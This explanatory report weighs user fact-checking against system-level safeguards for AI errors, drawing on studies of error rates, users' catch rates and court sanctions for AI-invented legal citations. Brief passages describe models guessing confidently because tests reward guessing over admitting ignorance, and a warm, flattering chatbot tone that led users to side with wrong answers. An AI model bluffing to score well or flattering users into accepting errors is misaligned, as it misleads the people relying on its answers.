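# Individual checking and system-level safeguards against AI errors

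## How AI errors cause harm and where they can be stopped

Chatbots, AI search summaries and office assistants all run on language models, which sometimes give wrong answers. Most companies that sell these tools admit this, usually in small print telling people to check important information. That advice leaves users to stop errors through individual checking, which means comparing an output with another source, or with what they already know, before acting on it. The alternative is a system-level safeguard, which reduces harm whether or not each user is vigilant. For example, a company can train its model to make fewer mistakes or design a product so that mistakes do less damage.

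An AI error is an output that is false, unsupported by its stated source, or wrong for the task. The popular term "hallucination" covers only invented content that reads fluently.

### Why language models produce fluent falsehoods

A language model learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and produces new text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Its developers train it in two stages, both of which contribute errors. In pretraining, the model learns how probable different stretches of text are. In post-training, the developers adjust it towards answers that people like and that score well on tests.

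In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyze how pretraining contributes to errors. They start with a task that looks easier than writing, which is to sort a half-and-half mix of valid statements and plausible errors. Any language model can do this, if imperfectly, by labeling a statement valid when it assigns that statement a probability above some threshold. The researchers prove that the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when sorting, minus two correction terms. These terms are small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, and when the model's probabilities roughly match real frequencies (which pretraining encourages).

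The proof applies well to birthdays because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, and nothing else about a person predicts the date. A model trained on text that rarely mentions someone's birthday therefore cannot tell the right date from the wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

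Errors can also have causes other than rare facts. The same model, asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", wrongly answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, probably in part because it processes text in chunks rather than letter by letter. A related model that spelled the word out first got it right. Bad source material can also cause errors. Shao's *New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025) describes how Google's AI Overview once presented as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees that power computers.

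Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model that is 30% sure of an answer expects 0.3 points from guessing and zero from admitting it doesn't know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the same research, compares two of the company's 2025 models on a test called SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22%, so o4-mini ranks first by accuracy. But o4-mini got 75% of the questions wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got only 26% wrong because it declined to answer about half of them.

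Human approval is a more disputed cause. People who rate answers during training often prefer a confident reply to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and a model that learns from their ratings learns to sound sure. But Kalai and colleagues point to work in which this sort of training reduced falsehoods such as conspiracy theories, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) treats the overall effect as an open debate. The training could both reduce popular myths and make the remaining errors sound more confident. Dan Klein, a professor at UC Berkeley, told the news site Axios that these systems are "plausibility engines" and not "truth engines" (*AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*).

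*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that it is easy to make a system that never hallucinates by combining a database of questions and answers with a calculator and having the system say "I don't know" to everything else. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the right answer as a failure, which would include "I don't know", while Kalai and colleagues count that reply as valid. A provider can therefore lower the error rate, but one drawback is that the system will refuse more questions.

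### From a wrong answer to a harmed person

Invented facts, like Kalai's three birthdays, are the kind of error most people have heard of. Unsupported citations are similar. Some cite a source that does not exist, as with the fabricated citations that Shao notes in legal filings. Others cite a real source that does not contain the claim, and these are harder to catch because a reader who only confirms that the document exists will miss the error.

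Omissions are even harder to notice, because every sentence may be true. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The answers to many of the questions were reliable, but where rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several chatbots gave one country's rule as if it applied everywhere. Axios describes a similar problem in medicine. In a Yale study, AI-drafted clinical notes often left out important details, such as how long a patient had had a symptom.

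An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, might also take a wrong action, such as booking a flight for the wrong day or deleting the wrong file. The user may see the error only after it has taken effect.

A single AI error can involve several parties. Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, has inserted invented passages into transcripts of medical conversations, a case Shao lists among the known harms. Suppose one such passage names a drug the patient never took. OpenAI is the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The hospital that installs a note-taking tool containing Whisper is the deployer. The doctor who reads the note and may act on it is the user. If the doctor signs the note and a colleague later prescribes based on it, the person harmed is the patient, a third party who never used the system.

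OpenAI could have stopped this error by improving the model. The hospital could have kept the recording beside the transcript so that doubtful lines were easy to replay, and the doctor could have checked the note against memory. The patient had no way to stop the error and never received the advice to "check important information".

In other cases the user bears the loss. Air Canada deployed a chatbot that misled a customer about bereavement fares, and the dispute went to a tribunal. The customer was the user, and no third party was involved.

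### A formula for expected harm

A simple product helps to compare the places where someone can intervene:

expected harm = N × e × (1 − c) × L

N is the number of outputs, and the error rate, e, is the share of them that are wrong. The catch rate, c, is the share of errors that the user notices and does not act on, so 1 − c is the share that gets through. L is the average loss per error that gets through.

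If 5% of 1,000,000 AI answers are wrong and users catch 20% of the 50,000 errors, 40,000 go uncaught. A training campaign that doubled the catch rate to 40% would still leave 30,000 uncaught. If the provider instead halved the error rate to 2.5%, there would be 25,000 errors, and users who still caught 20% of them would miss 20,000. To match that by checking alone, users would have to catch 60% of the original 50,000 errors, three times as many as before.

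Doubling the catch rate c reduces uncaught errors more than halving the error rate does only if users already catch more than a third of errors. When c is already high, a small improvement has a large effect, since raising it from 90% to 95% halves the uncaught errors. Much of the case for or against relying on ordinary users depends on whether their catch rate is anywhere near that high, which is an empirical question.

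Each of the four main ways to reduce harm acts on different terms:

| Lever | Effect in the formula |
|---|---|
| Checking by users | Raises c |
| Product design | Lowers e (a better model), lowers L (an undo button, a spending limit) or raises c (a link to the exact passage behind a claim) |
| Disclosure, such as a warning label | Aims to raise c |
| Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm | Changes what providers, deployers and users spend on all of these |

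A deployer can also lower N, by not using AI for a task at all.

The terms in the formula are not independent. Axios raises the worry that people may stop checking altogether once AI is right often enough. That would offset some of the benefit of a lower error rate, but not necessarily all of it. In the example above, if the error rate halves and users then stop checking entirely, 25,000 errors get through, still well below the original 40,000. With a halved error rate and no checking, fewer errors get through than before whenever users had been catching less than half of them.

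A subtler problem is that L is an average over uncaught errors only. If people catch the absurd mistakes but miss the plausible ones, and the plausible ones are those that lead to bad decisions, errors can do a great deal of harm even when the catch rate is respectable. The formula also leaves out other drawbacks, including the time people spend checking and the correct answers they wrongly reject.

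### Error rates in late 2026

The error rate depends so heavily on the questions that no single value of e applies even to one model. Two recent tests, one easy and one hard, give a sense of the range.

The easy test comes from Google DeepMind. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people would find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, which puts e at 2% to 4%. The prompts were also grouped into families of four close variants. The same five models got all four variants right on every repeated attempt for 80.5% to 92.4% of families. The leader was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, as Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

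A model that gets an easy question right today may get it wrong tomorrow, so a user who tested it once has learned less than they might think. These rates probably overstate the problem for everyday easy questions, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it, and 73% of the wrong answers involved reading images.

The hard test measures specialist knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The researchers' company, Artificial Analysis, keeps a running table of results on a revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the table. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong,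 so the model got about 12% wrong and declined to answer or only partly answered the remaining 9%.

The "hallucination rate" column in the same table is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, so it measures how often a model that lacks the answer gives a false one anyway. Claude Fable 5.2's rate is more than half (12 out of 21), although only about one in eight of its answers was wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%. The third-lowest, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that is unlikely to know much law or medicine. It probably declines most of the questions. Anyone who quotes a hallucination rate should say whether it is a share of all answers or only of those that were not correct.

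Major models do far worse on financial questions. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) describes research in which they failed to answer correctly in 57% of cases.

None of these tests samples what people actually ask, and the closest evidence on that is a little old. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 20.6% of real ChatGPT responses from GPT-4o contained at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 11.6% for the standard GPT-5 model and 4.8% for the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. The trend has continued since. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that OpenAI found 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims from GPT-5.5 Instant than from GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts. A provider can therefore halve e between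 one model and another.

### Why a low rate still means many errors

Suppose a billion people each ask an AI one question a day and 1% of the answers are wrong, a lower error rate than the best models had on DeepMind's easy questions. That is 10 million wrong answers a day. If users catch 20% of them, 8 million go unnoticed. Most will do no harm, because the question was idle or the mistake trivial. But if one in 10,000 of the unnoticed errors leads to a serious loss, 800 people will suffer such a loss each day.

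To an individual user, the same system looks excellent. Someone who asks one question a day gets a wrong answer about once every 100 days. If they check every answer and each check takes two minutes, they spend more than three hours for each error they find, so it's hard to call them lazy if they stop. If a billion people did this, they would spend about 33 million hours a day checking. A provider that cut the error rate from 1% to 0.5% would remove 5 million wrong answers a day, including those nobody would have checked.

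## How often ordinary users catch AI errors

The best argument for leaving users to catch AI errors is that they know things about their own questions that nobody else does. A provider can't tell whether someone asking about a drug dose is writing a novel or looking after a sick parent. The user knows, and can focus on checking the answers that matter, so no regulator has to decide in advance which questions are dangerous.

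Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. A quarter described checking more when a mistake would matter more. One respondent trusted ChatGPT completely "if it's ok to be wrong" but only 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. If most users behaved like this, they might come to little harm even if they caught few errors, because the ones they missed would mostly be trivial.

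Individual checking works only if users sense when an answer might be wrong, judge the stakes correctly and find the mistake when they look. Experiments have found problems with all three.

### Four steps to a caught error

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research on how people respond to AI mistakes and argue that many studies run several different things together. They separate skepticism (recognizing that an answer may need checking), verification (comparing it with another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). They also distinguish trying to verify an answer from succeeding. In order, then, a user must doubt the answer, check it, find the error and act on the finding. If each probability below assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, the catch rate is

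c = P(doubt) × P(check) × P(find) × P(act)

Users who succeed at each step 80% of the time catch only 41% of errors. To catch 90%, they would have to succeed at each step more than 97% of the time. The overall catch rate also can't exceed the success rate of the weakest step. If users doubt only 30% of wrong answers, they can catch at most 30%, however good their sources are.

The formula describes how users usually catch errors and leaves out cases where they skip a step. Some users check everything out of habit, with no particular doubt, and others reject an answer on a hunch without looking anything up.

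Nearly all of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate record whether users relied on the AI, but only six examine whether users verified its output, and two examine whether they were skeptical of it. A typical experiment therefore shows that users accepted an error but not at which step they went wrong.

### How many wrong answers people follow

In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) directly measured how often people catch AI errors. Across three experiments, 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

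Most of the puzzles came with a chat window running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the model randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation. Participants could consult it as much as they liked or ignore it.

In the first experiment, run in a laboratory with 359 people, those who had the chat window opened it for slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 79.8% of the AI's wrong answers, so they caught about 20%. People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chat window solved 71.0% when the AI's answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, including puzzles for which they never opened it. They were also more confident than people without AI (77 against 65 on a 100-point scale), even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

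People would have made some of the mistakes that followed the AI's advice even without it. The AI's wrong answer was always the one that tempts people anyway, and participants without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong. But the share of correct answers fell from 45.8% without AI to 31.5% with it, so some people would have done better without help.

Haste does not seem to be the main explanation. In the second experiment, people with 30 seconds per puzzle followed 72.3% of wrong answers, and people with no time limit followed 74.6%. Trust mattered more. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers.

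The third experiment gave the most encouraging result for individual checking. Shaw and Nave paid some of the 450 participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a $20 lottery and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious.

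Because the pay and the feedback came together, it is unclear which one helped people catch errors. People often get neither in daily life, where someone who believes a false date may never learn it was wrong. Even with both, people missed about 58 of every 100 errors, down from 80. Halving the AI's error rate instead would have left 40 uncaught.

### Who checks and what they find

Shaw and Nave's participants had to rely on their own reasoning, whereas most people can search the web. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. Three of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants could click a button to open a Google search or use any other site or chatbot, and a browser extension logged the pages they opened.

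Checking was mostly a personal habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opened none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check other sources. Participants were not measurably more likely to check wrong answers than right ones, so their doubt did not help them single out errors.

People who felt more familiar with a topic did worse when the chatbot was wrong, which weakens the case that users' own knowledge protects them. However, few participants claimed much familiarity with the topics, so this result may not apply to experts.

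Opening more web pages did not predict more right answers either, and the choice of questions helps to explain why. One asked which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognize themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and many websites wrongly put the elephants first. The researchers chose the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading search results, so a user who searched could easily find a page that repeated the error. This was a harder test than an everyday check such as looking up a train time, but the researchers had noticed that chatbots do make mistakes when sources conflict.

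People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate overall. But they were no more accurate on questions where they consulted more tools than usual, so the advantage may come from the kind of person who seeks a second AI opinion rather than from the second opinion itself.

A chatbot's tone can affect whether people act on what they find when they check its answers. Some participants got a warm version of the chatbot, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". They checked as often as the others but agreed with the chatbot more when it was wrong. Yazan and colleagues suggest that a friendly tone makes people more likely to side with the chatbot when sources conflict. Any effect on accuracy was too small to detect.

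These participants probably checked more than most people do, because they had a search button in front of them and knew the extension was logging their browsing. Most people who started the survey quit after the introduction, which the researchers blame on the extension. Those who stayed may therefore also be unusual.

Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) made the evidence much easier to reach in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*. They asked 917 people questions about online videos up to five minutes long, which appeared on the same screen as an AI assistant. For one group, the assistant was helpful for two rounds and then, without notice, began giving plausible wrong answers.

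In that last round, participants asked the assistant and then checked the video for only 15.7% of questions about the shortest videos and 13.8% about the longer ones. Those shares were up from 7.9% and 9.9% with the helpful assistant, so some people sensed a problem. Participants got only about 20% of answers right when they had not watched the relevant part of the video, but when they had, their accuracy was just 5 to 9 percentage points below that of people with no AI. Average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 throughout.

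The two experiments point to different weak steps. With the videos, finding the error was easy but few people looked. With the conflicting web pages, many people looked and it did them little good. (The people who chose to watch the videos may also have been more careful to begin with, which would exaggerate the benefit of watching.)

### Good answers that users lose

Medical questions test the claim that users know what is at stake for them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted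 website.

Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than the control group. They chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group.

Part of the loss occurred because users left out information that the model needed, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but users often left it out of their final response. Of the conditions that the models suggested, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those that users finally listed, so users did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

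Participants in every group also tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. A person who wrongly thinks little is at stake has no reason to check. For example, two users described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room and had no other answer to compare this advice with.

All three models date from 2024, and today's are much better. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether better models will help people make better decisions, because so much went wrong in the interactions between people and the models. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe them more fully.

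### What people say about their own checking

People often say they check AI output more carefully than the experiments suggest. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 38% said they always verify what ChatGPT tells them, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68.0% of participants said they always verify factual content, and 8.5% said they rarely verify anything.

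Other surveys suggest that users check AI output less often. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found only moderate agreement with the statement that people often double-check AI responses, and 38.9% said that a high-stakes subject prompts them to do so. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

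Wording probably explains some of the spread. Someone asked which kinds of output they "always verify" can tick "factual content" after looking up only a few dates. Faulty memory and pride may explain more of it. Some of the people who told Ryser and colleagues that they always verify also admitted to relying uncritically on AI summaries.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analyzed 489,283 exchanges from chatbot conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to contribute to research. When users replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked, 28.7% of their replies visibly questioned or disputed the answer.

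That figure misses people who checked an answer in another tab, because the logs don't record clicks or outside browsing. It also counts people who only asked the same chatbot "Are you sure?" and people who disputed a correct answer. The questioning was concentrated in some conversations, which fits the split Yazan and colleagues found between habitual checkers and non-checkers.

| Source | Type of evidence | Result |
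|---|---|---|
| *Verification Without Distrust* | Survey | 68% say they always verify factual content |
| Ryser and colleagues | Survey | 38% say they always verify |
| Yazan and colleagues | Logged browsing | 41% of people opened ordinary web pages for every question, 32% for none |
| Biswas and Lin | Chat logs | 28.7% of relevant replies questioned or disputed the answer |
| Møller and colleagues | Logged viewing | After asking an AI that had turned unreliable, people checked the video for 14% to 16% of questions |

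The rows cover different people and tasks, so they are only suggestive evidence of a gap between what people say and what they do. A firmer test would compare the same people's survey answers with their logs.

### What a half-wrong AI cannot show

Shaw and Nave made about half of the AI's answers wrong, as did Yazan and colleagues. Ordinary users see far fewer errors on most topics, so a 20% catch rate in a laboratory is a poor estimate of the rate in everyday use.

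People may catch a smaller share of AI errors in daily use than in experiments. An alert person has many chances to become suspicious of an AI that is wrong half the time, but very few if it is wrong 2% of the time. The video experiment was a little more realistic because the errors followed a run of good answers, and few people checked. But nearly all of the assistant's answers in the last round were wrong, which is also not typical of daily use.

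People could also catch more errors in daily use than the participants did. The participants had at most pennies at stake, and people may take more care with their own money or health. The researchers also picked wrong answers that sound plausible, while real errors include absurd ones that anyone would catch. Catching those would raise the overall detection rate, but probably wouldn't prevent much harm.

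The participants were also less gullible than they appear from the numbers. Nobody had told them the AI was rigged, and their experience with ordinary chatbots gave them some reason to trust it. Following an AI that is right 95% of the time is often sensible.

Comparisons within an experiment are safer to generalize than the raw percentages. For example, pay and feedback roughly doubled how often people rejected wrong answers, in groups that faced the same puzzles and the same share of errors.

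### When checking is worth the effort

Even a perfectly rational user would leave many answers unchecked. Let e be the error rate, as before, and let L now cover only the user's own loss from acting on a wrong answer. Let f be the chance that a check finds the error, and k the time and effort a check takes. Assume the user responds to any error they find.

Without a check, the expected loss is e × L. With a check, the user pays k and still suffers the loss when the check fails, for a total of k + e × (1 − f) × L. Checking is cheaper when

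e × f × L > k

Suppose f = 0.6, L = 100 and k = 3. Checking then pays only when more than 5% of answers are wrong.

| Error rate | Does the user check? | Errors that get through per 100 answers | User's expected cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 4 | 7 |
| 6% | Yes | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| 4.9% | No | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 2% | No | 2 | 2 |

When 10% of answers are wrong, the user checks every answer and misses 4 errors per 100 answers. If the provider improves the model until only 4.9% of answers are wrong, the user stops checking and misses all 4.9 errors per 100. The user is better off because their expected cost falls from 7 to 4.9, but a third party who depends on the user's work, such as a patient or a client, encounters more errors. If the error rate starts at 6% instead of 10%, the same improvement to 4.9% more than doubles the number of uncaught errors.

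This is a more precise version of the worry that people stop checking once AI is right often enough. The problem occurs only within a certain range of error rates. In the example, once the rate falls below 4%, fewer errors reach third parties than at 10%, even though nobody checks. Even within that range, total harm doesn't necessarily rise. Going from 10% to 4.9% makes the user better off by 2.1 per answer and lets through an extra 0.9 errors per 100 answers. The change therefore does more harm than good only if each uncaught error harms third parties by more than about 233, over twice as much as it harms the user.

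The rule supports part of the case for individual checking. A user who knows that L is large for one question and tiny for another can check only the first, whereas a blanket instruction to check everything would make them check both. But users have to guess e, which can be far higher for financial questions than for simple ones. Someone who learned to trust a chatbot on everyday questions could also trust its answers about their pension.

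A low f also gives users little reason to check. If a search is likely to return the same mistake, as with the elephants, the user spends k and gains very little. People may leave such answers unchecked because checking has helped them so little before.

### The cost of rejecting right answers

A user who distrusted every answer would catch every error but get no benefit from AI. Underreliance, the rejection of right answers, is therefore also a problem. In the video experiment, a helpful assistant raised accuracy by 27 to 35 percentage points among people who had not watched the relevant part. They would have lost most of that gain by ignoring the assistant.

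Rejecting right answers matters more as AI improves, because there are more of them to reject. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who opened the chat rejected 20.2% of wrong answers and 7.3% of right ones. If users behaved the same way towards 1,000 answers of which 95% were right, they would catch about 10 of the 50 errors and reject about 69 of the 950 right answers, or roughly seven right answers for each error caught. At the rates Shaw and Nave measured with pay and feedback, the ratio would be about 3.5 to one. These ratios are only illustrative, because people would probably reject fewer answers of both kinds if they knew the AI was that reliable.

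Someone who rejects a good answer often loses little, perhaps a few minutes finding it elsewhere. But rejecting it can also lead to a worse decision, as when participants in Bean and colleagues' study passed over a correct diagnosis. Yazan and colleagues found that participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot did better when the chatbot was wrong and worse when it was right.

The rule for when checking pays can include this cost. Let r be the chance that a check leads the user to drop a right answer, and B the loss when that happens. Checking then pays only if

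e × f × L − (1 − e) × r × B > k

With r = 5% and B = 20, the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile rises from 5% to about 6.6%.

### Whether training and AI literacy last

If feedback can double the catch rate within a few puzzles, training might also help. Some evidence suggests that knowledge of AI does. Yazan and colleagues asked participants how well they knew seven terms, including "token" and "hallucination". Those with higher scores were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, and not clearly less accurate when it was right. They did not check more often, so their advantage may lie in how they judged what they found. But people who know these terms may also differ in other ways, and the researchers did not test whether teaching the terms improves accuracy.

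What people learn about AI probably also affects how well they catch its errors. In studies that Blanchard and colleagues review, descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people detect its errors, whereas general warnings had weak and mixed effects. Users may struggle to identify these weak spots themselves, since even experts in a field can have trouble telling which tasks AI will do badly.

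It is much less clear how long any such gain lasts. Shaw and Nave's participants got feedback over seven puzzles in a single session, so the results don't show whether they were any more careful a month later. Blanchard and colleagues list the effect of training over repeated use as a question for future research.

Ordinary experience may make people rely on AI more. Between the first and third rounds of the video experiment, the number of people who went straight to the AI rose by 15% for the shortest videos and 17% for the longer ones, while fewer relied on watching the video. The assistant had given them good answers in the first two rounds but was about to stop doing so for one group.

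## Checking as a professional or legal duty

Individual checking should be especially likely to work when lawyers check court cases cited by AI. Lawyers are trained to look up cases, have databases for doing so, and can be fined for filing something false, whereas ordinary users have little training in checking sources and are rarely penalized for not doing it. An invented case is also one of the easiest AI errors to catch, because the lawyer only has to find out whether the case exists.

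### How a false citation gets into a court filing

A legal citation gives the names of the parties, a volume and page number, the court and the year in a fixed format. A language model can produce a citation in this format for a case that doesn't exist, or attach an invented quotation or ruling to a real case. The error reaches the court if a lawyer pastes the citation into a filing and signs it without looking up the case.

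Some lawyers may use AI without meaning to. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post quoting the Guardian, describes a senior British prosecutor who cited a nonexistent case that reportedly came from an AI answer in a web search. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a 2025 study found that specialist legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

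American courts mostly punish these errors under rules that predate chatbots. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) explains that under Rule 11 of the federal rules, the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it even if a legal research tool supplied the citation. Rule 9011 is the equivalent in bankruptcy courts. Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* reports that a judge applying that rule ordered a lawyer to send the sanctions opinion to her clients, opposing counsel and judges in all her active cases. Florida's Supreme Court went further in May 2026 and amended its rules to require that filings include verification that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a special certification rule for AI but decided against it.

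### The Alabama Supreme Court case

In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court dismissed an appeal because of AI errors. As Justice McCool explains in *Laurie Ibach and Mark Stewart v. Bruce Stewart* (2026), two siblings had sued their uncle over family trusts and lost. Their lawyer's opening brief on appeal cited cases that did not exist and attributed quotations to real cases that did not contain them. The uncle's lawyers pointed this out in their response.

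In his reply, the siblings' lawyer admitted only to misquoting two law journal articles, which he blamed on using an AI research tool for the first time, and promised that the mistake would "not recur". His next sentence cited two nonexistent cases, one of which the uncle's lawyers had already told him they could not find. He also cited a real case about public school funding in Alabama to support a point about dishonest trustees.

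Catching an error takes four steps. His opponents had completed the first for him by giving him good reason to doubt his citations, but he still didn't check them properly.

The court ordered him to pay $17,200 towards the uncle's legal costs and double the court's costs. It also required another lawyer to sign anything he files there in future, and referred him to the state bar. McCool blamed the lawyer's failure to verify his work, not AI, and considered it irrelevant whether he had acted intentionally or carelessly.

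The dismissal also penalized the clients, siblings who had not written the briefs. Justice Sellers objected that they could hardly have consented to citing fake cases. He would have upheld the lower court's decision on its merits, so the siblings would still have lost, but not as a punishment for their lawyer's conduct.

A lawyer who knows about AI errors may still fail to correct them properly. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who led his firm's subcommittee on AI. The firm had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff. When he learned that his filing contained invented quotations, he deleted only the quotation marks, so the filing still misdescribed the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

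### How common such cases are

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* put the total at more than 1,400 in spring 2026, when Charlotin thought the rate had leveled off at 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reports a total of 2,334 by late November.

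The number of cases per quarter now seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had 117 for the fourth quarter with more than five weeks to go, a pace of about 200 for the quarter. The true decline is probably less steep, because he keeps finding older decisions. The first-quarter count is now well above the quarterly figure he estimated in the spring, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too.

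Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. If he is right, the improvement came mainly from AI making fewer errors rather than lawyers catching more of them. Some errors may also have become harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or statements of law.

Most US entries involve people representing themselves, who aren't trained checkers. When Vaquill analyzed the database in October 2026, they accounted for 885 of the 1,492 US entries, and lawyers for 587. But entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses on AI.

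### Why the counts are not a failure rate

The database shows that some lawyers keep filing false citations. It can't be used to work out what share of AI errors lawyers miss, because nobody knows how many they catch before filing. If AI tools had put false citations into 1,000 draft filings by American lawyers, the 587 entries would mean that lawyers had missed more than half. If the tools had done so in 100,000 drafts, the same 587 entries would mean that lawyers had caught 99.4%.

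Even those figures rest on the assumption that courts find every false citation that lawyers miss. An error enters the database only if the lawyer misses it, someone else notices it, and a judge discusses it in a decision that Charlotin can find.

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 American entries with roughly 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023, or one in 41,000. Clio, which sells software to law firms, acknowledges that the count omits uncaught errors. A bigger problem is that the 40 million include every case in which nobody used AI. The figure suggests that false citations reach only a tiny share of court cases, but it is almost no evidence of how well lawyers check AI output.

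The size of the penalties might help explain why some lawyers don't check. The rule for ordinary users, that checking is worthwhile when e × f × L > k, can also apply to a single citation. Suppose looking up a case takes $25 worth of a lawyer's time (k) and always exposes a fake (f = 1). Among the US lawyer entries that record a payment, Vaquill found a median of $3,000, including awards of the other side's fees. With L = $3,000, checking is worthwhile if more than about 0.8% of citations are fake (e). If courts notice only one fake in ten, the expected penalty falls to $300 and the threshold rises to about 8%.

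Many lawyers would lose much more than $3,000. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$55K Sanctions Related in Part to AI-Hallucination-Filled Court Filings* (2026) describes a case in which a federal judge in Alabama imposed $55,000 in sanctions and recommended that the state bar find a lawyer incompetent to practice. Most lawyers presumably also care about their clients and reputations. But a lawyer who thinks the tool almost never invents cases, and nobody will notice if it does, has little selfish reason to look up each case it cites.

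### Automation bias among doctors

Checking AI output is harder for doctors than for lawyers, because no database lists the correct diagnosis for each patient. Doctors can also show automation bias, the tendency to favor a machine's output over contrary evidence.

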